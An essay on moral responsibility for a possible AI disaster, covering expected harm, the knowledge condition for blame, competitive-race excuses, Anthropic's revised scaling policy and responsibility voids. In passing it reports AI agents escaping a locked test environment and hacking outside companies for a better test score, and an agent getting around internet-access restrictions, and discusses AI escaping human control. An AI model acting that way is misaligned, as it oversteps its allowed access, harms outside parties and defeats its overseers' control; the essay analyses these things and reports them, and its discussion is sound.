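Suppose that releasing a new model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. The expected harm of the release is then 1,000 deaths. Suppose also that 1,000 engineers built the model and 10 million subscribers paid for it. If we follow Kagan and assign each person the average effect for their group, one engineer's work has an expected harm of one death, and one subscription has an expected harm of one ten-thousandth of a death. These figures are not shares of a single total, because the release needed both labour and money. The question in each case is how far the person's real effect is from the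 average.

A subscriber's effect is probably well below the average. Unlike Kagan's shopper, she pays the company directly, so it certainly receives her money. But the company decides whether to train its next model based on forecasts in which one subscription is lost to rounding, and it can borrow money or raise it from investors if revenue falls a little short. These are buffers of the kind Budolfson describes. If they reduce her effect to 1 percent of the average, the expected harm is a millionth of a death, about the same as from driving a hundred miles on American roads. The good she gets or does with the product could easily outweigh that harm, though someone who thinks the disaster is much more likely should use a larger number.

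The other accounts give much the same result. Her payment is a cause on the NESS test if we can divide up the money, but so is the payment of everyone who ever bought anything from the company. On Nefsky's account, she helps only if the company might still fail to build the model for lack of subscribers, which is more likely for a struggling start-up than for a rich company. On Kutz's view, she is hardly involved, since she wants help with her tax return and doesn't intend to do her part in building anything. A corporation that signs a contract for a large part of the company's revenue cannot use the same defence.

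If one engineer resigns, the company can usually hire someone else, and the release may be only a little later. But even if the replacement makes up for nine-tenths of the first engineer's effect, on these numbers the expected harm of his work is still a tenth of a death. Few people would accept a job with a one in ten chance of killing someone unless it also did a great deal of good. Some jobs give an engineer much more effect than average. An engineer who runs the safety tests, or who decides which safeguards to switch off, may determine whether a dangerous model is released at all. At Uber, for example, a handful of engineers turned off their car's ability to brake hard.

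The NESS test and Nefsky's account also count against the engineer if skilled staff are scarce, because the project could then fail for lack of people like him. Kutz's view fits him better than it fits the subscriber, because he means to do his part in building the model and can't disown the project by saying his part was small. But helping to build a useful product that carries a risk is very different from helping to burn a city. If the company was justified in releasing the model, the engineer has not taken part in a wrong.

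The company can't appeal to the size of its contribution, because there is no buffer between its decision and the release, and it is one of a few companies rather than one of millions of customers. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, and either model would have been enough to cause the disaster, each release is a cause on the NESS test, just as each factory's toxin was a cause in the lake case. Kutz's view adds less here, because rival companies aren't carrying out a common plan.

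A company could still argue that its rivals would have created the same danger anyway, but that argument relies on competition, not on the company's contribution being small. For it to reduce the company's expected harm from 1,000 deaths to the average subscriber's one ten-thousandth of a death, the chance that rivals would not have created the danger could be no more than one in ten million.

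## Whether public warnings remove the excuse of ignorance

No one was to blame for the cleaner's death in the fire-brigade case, because no one knew that washing powder made the uniforms carcinogenic. A company might also plead ignorance after an AI disaster. This would sound strange from executives who have warned about the dangers of their own technology since 2023, but whether ignorance excuses them depends on what a person has to know to deserve blame.

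### What a person has to know

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. To deserve blame, John seemingly has to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what it might lead to, and the fact that he could do something else.

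Suppose John presses a button that makes Mary fall. If he thinks the button is a light switch, he is ignorant of a fact. If he knows that Mary will fall, but grew up believing that men may hurt women who offend them, his ignorance is moral. Factual ignorance normally excuses people, but philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance does.

A person can be to blame for a harm without having been certain that it would happen. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man called Dorfman who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, and puts it in his wife's tea. This time the arsenic is real, and she dies. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he didn't know that it was arsenic, but he is just as much to blame as if he had known. So an AI executive who believed that a disaster was likely can't escape blame by pointing out that nobody could be sure.

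Ignorance may also be a person's own fault. John may have thrown away the manual his employer gave him, or ignored a warning sign above the button. Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that blame of this kind is much rarer than people think. Throwing away a manual is an act like any other, so John is to blame for it only if he was aware that it was wrong. If he wasn't, we have to find an earlier act that explains his ignorance of that, and so on, until we reach something he did while believing that, all things considered, he shouldn't. Many careless people never do such a thing, so they would have an excuse.

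Most philosophers think this argument goes wrong somewhere. Alexander Guerrero holds that people can be to blame for doing something they admit may well be wrong, because uncertainty about harming others is a reason for restraint. William FitzPatrick thinks ignorance is culpable if it comes from vices such as arrogance or laziness and the person could reasonably have done better. Neil Levy replies that we can't reasonably expect arrogant people to correct a vice they don't recognise in themselves. Other philosophers ask only whether the person could and should have known. In one of their cases, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car, gets caught up in a long dispute at her children's school, and forgets about the dog. She still seems to be to blame, although she bears the dog no ill will.

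What a person knows about other people can matter too. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the heads of four companies each privately think their race is reckless but believe the other three are untroubled. All four know about the danger, but it isn't common knowledge, so none of them would bother to propose a joint slowdown. In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter against government pressure to loosen limits on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they said dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

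### The record

On May 30, 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its signatories said that reducing this risk should be "a global priority" and compared it to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. It also notes that no Meta leaders had signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. In the statement, they did not explain how AI might cause extinction, mention a race to develop AI, or ask any company to stop.

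The second warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

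The letter appeared on July 28, 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao), and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress.

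On September 28, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Their co-authors included Pachocki, Hinton, Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. A few thousand researchers now work on the most advanced models, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more, who would help build better successors. Anthropic had reported that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

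Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* describes the paper's projection that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI research were fully automated and research effort kept producing gains as it has in the past. Chan and colleagues warn that superintelligent systems might permanently escape human control, and that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they signed in a personal capacity and say that limited computing hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

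Meta's leaders had not signed in 2023, but on November 22, 2026, the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a post that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over AI that improves itself without constraints (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

### An argument from the warnings

These warnings suggest an argument against the claim that an AI race could end in disaster with no culpable actor:

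1. Public warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe have reached the people who run frontier developers.
2. These people therefore believe that there is a serious risk, or should believe it.
3. If such a catastrophe happens, this belief is enough to meet the knowledge condition of blame for it.
4. At least one of these people also meets the other conditions of blame.
5. So someone is to blame for the catastrophe.

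The first premise is safe to assume of executives, many of whom wrote or signed the warnings. Mowshowitz notes that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing from the 2026 letter, but Musk signed a call for a pause in AI development in March 2023 (Los Angeles Times, 2023). The premise is less safe to assume of a junior engineer and false of many subscribers, but the argument needs only one culpable person.

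It is also becoming harder for officials to say that nobody told them. The employees addressed their letter to the US government. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published, lawmakers described recent incidents with AI agents as a "warning shot to us all".

### Signing, believing and disagreeing

People can sign something they don't believe. The Los Angeles Times ran its article under a headline questioning whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. If it was, the executives who signed it might be able to say they never thought the danger was real, but they would have to admit to misleading the public about a matter of life and death, and they would need a good reason for dismissing a danger that many scientists take seriously. More often, perhaps, people believe a warning without thinking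 about it much. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes". Not thinking about a warning is a poor excuse, because an executive who signs one and doesn't think of it in a launch meeting still believes it, just as a driver still knows the speed limit while thinking about lunch.

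The more serious doubt about the second premise is that experts disagree. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the employees' letter was too mild, described the disagreement as whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20 percent or at least 90 percent. He added that engineers would immediately close a bridge if they disagreed this much about its safety. Soares was making a polemical point rather than reporting a survey, and he left out the sceptics. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, thinks that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence and that concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*.

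Disagreement does not make the risk zero, though. Suppose an executive is 90 percent confident that the sceptics are right and that there is no danger at all. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent, the low end of the 10–20 percent that Hinton has given for AI wiping out humanity. Her own estimate of the risk should then be

$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times 0.1=0.01$$

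A one percent chance that everyone dies is enormous, and on Guerrero's view it is enough to require restraint. To have an excuse, she would need to be almost certain that the sceptics are right, and have good reasons for it. An executive who tells investors that automated research is close will find that hard to argue. (The one percent is the risk from the whole industry. The risk that her company adds may be smaller.)

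Disagreement about timing excuses older decisions better than recent ones. Hinton said on October 3, 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. An engineer who joined a company in 2021 expecting decades of slow progress may have been reasonable, but if he is still there in late 2026, his 2021 beliefs can't excuse what he does now. Climate ethicists face a similar question about when emitters could no longer plead ignorance.

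### A type of harm and a particular one

Someone can foresee that AI may be dangerous without foreseeing a particular disaster. Whether that satisfies the third premise depends on how specific foresight has to be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dispute about this. Some philosophers think John must have realised that Mary might break an arm, or at least suffer that kind of harm. Others think it's enough if he realised that someone might get hurt.

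The strict requirement matters most when we trace blame back to an earlier choice. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, discusses Manuel Vargas's objection that in many cases where tracing looks plausible, the person couldn't have foreseen the outcome when making the earlier choice. Timpe thinks the problem is much smaller once we understand the knowledge condition properly. An AI company could use Vargas's point to argue that when it decided in 2023 to build a larger model, it couldn't have known that a later version would disable a hospital network in 2028.

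But if foresight had to be this detailed, a man who dropped bricks from a motorway bridge could plead that he hadn't foreseen hitting a blue van. The description can't be too general either, because everyone knows that any technology might somehow hurt someone. A sensible test is whether the warning was specific enough to show what precautions to take. Thompson's oil executive, for example, knew enough to supervise hurried crews better.

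Later warnings meet this test better than earlier ones. An engineer can't tell from the phrase "extinction from AI" which safeguard to install. The 2026 letter and the September paper describe a mechanism, automated research that outruns human oversight, and Chan and colleagues list precautions against it, such as embedded auditors and isolated research environments. Incidents can be even more informative. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If a similar agent escapes from a similar environment next year and does far more damage, the company can't say it didn't know this could happen.

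Even so, a company may be ignorant of something no one could have imagined. Alexandra Frye's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, of things we know we don't know, and opaque ignorance, of things we can't yet imagine. Companies can investigate what they are consciously ignorant of. When a harm comes from opaque ignorance, Frye thinks we should judge them more gently, but that they still have to put things right quickly, explain what happened and pay compensation. The third premise is therefore true for the kinds of harm that people warned about, and false for harms no one could have imagined.

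### Knowing without being able to stop

The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument. A passenger isn't to blame for a crash just because they knew the road was icy. The employees admitted the danger in their letter but also offered an excuse, saying that no company could easily slow down by itself. Axios compared the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on regardless of what the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped.

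Common knowledge helps a little here. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved. Executives can no longer say they kept quiet because they thought their rivals would laugh at the idea. But even if they know their rivals are worried, they may not know whether those rivals would stop if they did.

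Awareness of alternatives may be part of the knowledge condition. Levy thinks people deserve blame only if they believed they had other options. Carolina Sartorio disagrees, and thinks people can be to blame even if they were sure they had none, as long as this belief played no part in their decision. Wang's warning matters on Levy's view because he said in a follow-up post that "this path is not inevitable" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)). But he had also written that a good future probably requires the whole industry to behave differently, which is an alternative for the industry and not necessarily for Meta.

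Knowing about a risk doesn't make it wrong to take it either, as the surgeon's case shows. An executive may believe that her company is more careful than its rivals, and that the world is safer if it stays ahead. If she is right, she may be doing nothing wrong. If she is wrong about the facts, her mistake may or may not be reasonable. If she understands the facts but gives too much weight to her company's success, her ignorance is about morality. Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse her unless that ignorance was her own fault, but philosophers who judge people by the concern they show for others would not excuse her.

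### Warning and carrying on

The companies have mostly continued developing AI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training after their incidents, but that both were said to be working on more powerful models. Does a company that warns people and carries on deserve more blame than one that says nothing?

Blame depends on what a company knew, and a company that warns the public knew no more than a silent company with the same information. The warning may still make the company look worse, because it proves that the company knew. Suppose two factories both know that their boilers may explode, and only one tells the neighbours. The factory that warns them is less to blame, because the neighbours can move away or call an inspector. If we blamed it more, factories would learn to keep quiet or to avoid inspecting their boilers.

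Warning the public about a danger is no substitute for fixing it. A surgeon's warning can make a risky operation permissible because the patient can refuse it. People can't refuse to live in a world with superintelligent AI, so a company doesn't gain their consent by warning them. The warning reduces the company's blame if it makes a disaster less likely, for instance by helping a government pass a law that the company then obeys. A company that warns of a disaster but lobbies against such a law has only disclosed the risk.

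Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, made a similar complaint about Wang, whose post did not say that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so (quoted in Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Wang's defence was that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months and was investing more in safety every day. Both points are relevant because they concern what the company did, but whether they are enough depends on what else Meta could reasonably have done.

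### What is left of "no culpable actor"

The warnings are consistent with the claims that nobody intends a disaster and that nobody could prevent one alone, and the employees more or less assert both. The claim that no one acts wrongly could still be true, but it has become harder to defend, because people who know about a danger have to take more care than people who don't. For it to be true, every frontier developer would have to have taken that much care.

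Public warnings remove some of the support for the idea that people are to blame only for their own parts. In the factory where ten workers each skip one check, a worker might say that he never imagined an explosion. He can't say this if a notice on the wall explains that the last explosion happened because several people skipped their checks. If warnings describe a kind of harm, ignorance can't be the reason people aren't to blame for it, although there may be other reasons.

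The remaining claim is that everyone who acts wrongly has an excuse. The executives who signed the warnings can no longer plausibly plead ignorance, except about harms that nobody foresaw. For other harms, they would have to show that they had no reasonable alternative.

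## Competitive pressure as an excuse

A company that knowingly took a grave risk can offer a justification or an excuse, a distinction the philosopher J. L. Austin drew in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). To justify itself, it argues that going ahead was right, perhaps because a more reckless rival would otherwise have taken the lead. To excuse itself, it admits that going ahead was wrong but argues that it had no reasonable choice. People who say "we can't stop, because our rivals won't" are often offering some of each. If every company in an AI race had a justification, none would be acting wrongly, whereas if they had only excuses, all would be acting wrongly but none would deserve blame.

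### Necessity and duress

Lawyers usually treat necessity as a justification and duress as an excuse. Aristotle's sea captain acts from necessity when he throws the cargo overboard to save the ship, and he does the right thing even if he owes the owner some money afterwards. A taxi driver is under duress if a gang threatens to break his legs unless he drives them to a house where they will break someone else's. He does wrong if he drives them, because he saves his own legs by helping them injure a stranger, but most people in his place would give in.

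Criminal courts accept duress as a defence only within narrow limits. The threat normally has to be of death or serious injury, and the person must have had no safe way to avoid it. English courts also refuse the defence to someone who chose to join a gang and should have expected its threats.

A company under competitive pressure is in a very different position from the taxi driver. If it slows down, it may lose customers, staff and investors, or even go bankrupt. But we expect companies to bear such losses rather than endanger people. A drug company that can't make its drug safe has to abandon the drug, even if that ruins the company.

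Many people in AI also joined the race knowing that it might be dangerous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls facing the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" years before he co-founded Anthropic. Companies also add to the pressure themselves. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had submitted draft papers for a public offering and Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion while their leaders were backing a slower pace. An executive who promises investors fast growth can't then claim that their impatience put him under duress. A government has a better claim to duress, since it may fear a rival's weapons as well as its products.

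### George and the zealous chemist

Companies mostly rely instead on the justification that if they stop, someone less careful will do the same thing. The philosopher Bernard Williams tested this argument in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), which argues against the view that people should always do whatever produces the most well-being.

In his story, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health and small children, and can't find work. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. So if George takes the job, his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly.

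A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job. Bernard Williams thought many people would doubt that this could be the right answer at all. He argued that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and asks him to set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences.

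One reply is that George is being self-indulgent, because the people whom the weapons would kill gain nothing from his clear conscience. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2000 that integrity has to rest on living a decent life, not just on believing that one does. If George knew that his refusal would lead to more deaths, it's doubtful that he could still think well of himself for refusing.

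These replies have some force, but less for AI companies. There is only one job in the story, so George keeps the zealous chemist out by taking it. A careful AI company that carries on doesn't stop its reckless rival from training models too, and the rival may hurry more because it has another competitor to beat. To make the rival safer, the careful company has to do something else, such as hire away its researchers or show regulators that safeguards are affordable.

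George also knows from a reliable source that the other man is worse, whereas the heads of AI companies make this comparison themselves. If four of them each carry on because the other three are less careful, at least three of them are mistaken. George's justification depends on what he does in the job, since taking it improves only his own income if he works as zealously as the other man would have.

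Anthropic's leaders say a careful company can improve its rivals through a "race to the top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's example from recruiting. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this, but he thinks Anthropic's racing also induces others to race. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei admits. If so, the argument may justify Anthropic's staying in the industry but not its speed.

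### Two kinds of race

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to race or to hold back until their safeguards are ready. In the tables below, the first number is how good an outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers reflect both profits and each company's own fear of a disaster.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
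| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Now suppose both companies fear a disaster more, so that neither wants to race if the other is willing to wait. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

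| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still better for A if B races, but if B holds back, A does better by holding back too. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability $p$, A expects $4p$ from holding back and $3p+(1-p)$ from racing. Holding back is better when

$$4p>3p+(1-p),\quad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

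In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects $3p$ from holding back and $4p+(1-p)=3p+1$ from racing, so racing is better however much A trusts B.

"We had no reasonable choice" is therefore a weaker excuse in the assurance game. A company that races believes its rival will probably race too, but it can try to change that belief by asking about the rival's plans, announcing its own, and letting outsiders check them. With these numbers, it only needs enough trust to think its rival is more likely to cooperate than not.

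In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back isn't enough, because B would gain by breaking it. But if a law took 2 from any company that raced, racing would bring 2 instead of 4 when the other company held back, and −1 instead of 1 when it raced. Holding back would then be better either way. The companies would each get 3 instead of 1, so they have a selfish reason to support the law as well as a moral one.

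In both games, then, a company still has a duty to offer a mutual limit, let others verify that it complies, and support rules that bind everyone. Competition excuses it, at most, from holding back alone, and offering to stop if the others stop doesn't require that. Similarly, the taxi driver may have an excuse for driving the gang to the house, but not for failing to call an ambulance once they let him go.

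*Coordinated Pausing* describes what such an offer could look like. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would analyse the capability and put precautions in place before resuming.

The tables can mislead. A score of 0 might stand for bankruptcy or for a year of lower profits, and neither table counts the people outside the companies who would die in a disaster. A factory may save money by dumping its waste in a river whatever other factories do, but that doesn't excuse the dumping. The payoffs can also change. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states that compete to deploy a dangerous technology, and examines how their willingness to cut corners depends on their relative knowledge, how much performance they give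 up for safety, and how hostile they are to each other.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains this pledge. The policy attributes the removal to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

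This is George's justification, not a plea of duress. It was also a forecast, since Anthropic wrote that the situation had not yet arisen. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought pausing appropriate. So it can claim only that pausing alone may be the wrong choice, not that it has no choice.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that meeting the old policy's later requirements, such as protecting models from state-backed thieves, might have meant pausing for years. He also argues that the pledge distorted Anthropic's judgment, because staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model lacked the capabilities that would trigger a pause. This is a good objection to letting a company grade its own tests, but outside judges could have addressed it without ending the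 pledge.

Karnofsky also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies just behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company thinks the danger is exaggerated, it may prefer a race even to a pause that everyone joins, and no offer will persuade it. A law could still bind it, which makes the duty to support regulation more important. Karnofsky adds that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

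The new policy still includes some conditional promises. Anthropic will delay development if it is clearly in the lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such a case, until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. This resembles the offer to cooperate if others do that an assurance game calls for, but the second promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless.

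According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could relax if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will adopt the strongest ones only if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Two companies with the old policy would both start with strong safeguards and have no reason to relax them, but two companies with the new one, neither clearly ahead, could each wait indefinitely for the other to adopt the strongest safeguards.

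Williams and Freund still came to view the update fairly positively because they think honesty is better than a pledge Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. But they argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objecting that Anthropic now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic.

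### Offers to slow down

Amodei partly answered these complaints on September 12, 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic took the first step on its own, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

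The evaluators matter because a mutual limit is of little use if nobody can check it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that they could see "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. But they check a company's practices without limiting how fast it develops AI. Amodei also said that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product, which may excuse a company for not signing one, but not for failing to ask the government to permit it.

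Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call, though neither endorsed the whole plan. If their companies keep racing, they can still point to Meta. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and had cited Meta's delay of its Muse model. His position gives the other companies a better excuse but weakens Meta's, because he can't easily say later that he wanted to stop and his rivals wouldn't let him. He would instead need to justify continuing, by arguing that each company could manage the risk by itself.

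In his November follow-up, Amodei wrote that how dangerous AI becomes depends largely on its developers and the societies that govern it, and he proposed principles for legislation. He also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. If true, this is evidence against the claim of "no reasonable alternative", because the company is still one of the leaders despite these sacrifices.

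### Short pauses and long ones

OpenAI also showed in 2026 that a leading company can stop for a while. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, the Press Trust of India reported a second pause, after an agent got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

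A company that has paused for two weeks can't say that competition makes every pause impossible, but that is weak evidence about whether it could take a long one. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would still be two and a half months ahead after a two-week pause, but three months behind after a six-month pause.

A partial pause can also set a company back less than it seems, because its researchers may keep improving their methods and it may keep buying hardware. *We're Not Ready* warns that progress could be extraordinarily fast after a temporary ban that covered large training runs but not these other improvements. Shelving a release has a similar limitation, because the company may still use the unreleased model to build the next one. Musk remarked, according to Outlook India, that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

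OpenAI also had reasons to pause that didn't depend on its rivals. Its agents were breaking into other people's computers, which could lead to lawsuits, and it could improve its own safeguards whatever other companies did. Competitive pressure is hardly an excuse for harms like this. Uber could likewise put a second operator back in its cars without waiting for its competitors.

A pause to give safety researchers what Amodei called "an extra year or two" is different, because everyone would benefit but the company that paused would bear most of the burden. If its rivals carried on, researchers might not even get the extra time. Competition may well excuse a company for refusing to pause alone for that long, but only if it has seriously offered to pause together with the others.

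## Formal proofs about outcomes no individual is responsible for

Ignorance and competitive pressure excuse people individually. A responsibility void would instead come from how people's choices combine, even if everyone were well informed and free to choose. If voids are possible, an AI race might end in one. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to prove when voids can occur, and their answers depend heavily on how they define "responsible".

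### A decision that every member opposes

The debate started with the discursive dilemma, a problem about committees that the philosopher Philip Pettit introduced in 2001. In it, a group reaches a conclusion that all its members reject. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) gives an example in which A, B and C decide whether to invite a candidate to a job interview. They will invite her only if she is a good researcher, a good teacher and likely to do her share of administration. They decide each criterion separately by majority vote.

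| | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good researcher? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good teacher? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does administration? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invite her? | No | No | No | Yes, because she passed all three criteria |

Each member thinks the candidate fails a different criterion, so each would turn her down. But the committee votes two to one that she meets each criterion, so it invites her.

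Suppose the invitation was a mistake. Pettit argued that in a case like this, no member is responsible for the decision, because all of them opposed it. Braham and van Hees replied in 2011, and again in *Voids or Fragmentation* in 2018, that the members could have voted strategically. If A had voted no on teaching as well as on research, A and B would have outvoted C on teaching, and the candidate would have failed. B and C could each have done something similar, so any one of them could have stopped the invitation.

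Whether there is a void then depends on whether members may vote against their real opinions. Braham and van Hees call this a normative void because it exists only if a moral rule forbids an available vote. For example, a judge who thinks a contract is valid shouldn't deny it just to get the verdict she prefers. But even without voting against their opinions, any of the committee members could have looked at the result and asked for a final vote on whether to invite the candidate, who would have lost by three votes to none.

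In an epistemic void, everyone has a false but justified belief about the situation. Suppose the three committee members are trying out a new voting system, and each has good reason to think it's a test run, but the system is live. They click yes on everything, and the candidate gets an invitation. None of them is responsible, because none thought the votes might count. Braham and van Hees think committees need not worry much about normative or epistemic voids, but they admit their arguments for this are not very convincing in other settings.

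### The avoidance condition

Braham and van Hees consider a person responsible for an outcome if the person can act on reasons, their act was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test, and they had another option that was less likely to be a cause. They call this last requirement the avoidance condition.

To state it exactly, they define the avoidance potential of an option as the probability that it will not be a cause of the outcome, given what the person believes about other people's choices. If person $i$ chooses option $s$, its avoidance potential for outcome $A$ is

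$$\rho_i(A,s)=\sum_{s_{-i}\in h_i(s,A)}p_i(s_{-i})$$

where $h_i(s,A)$ contains the combinations of other people's choices with which $s$ would not be a cause of $A$, and $p_i$ is the probability that $i$ gives each combination. The condition is met if some other option $s'$ had a higher avoidance potential, so that $\rho_i(A,s')>\rho_i(A,s)$.

This condition compares a person's possible acts and doesn't require that any of them would have prevented the outcome. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together got more votes than he did in each state. No single Nader voter could have changed the result, but Braham and van Hees count those voters as responsible for Bush's victory because voting for Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it. Gore's voters are not responsible, because they already chose the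 best way to avoid that outcome.

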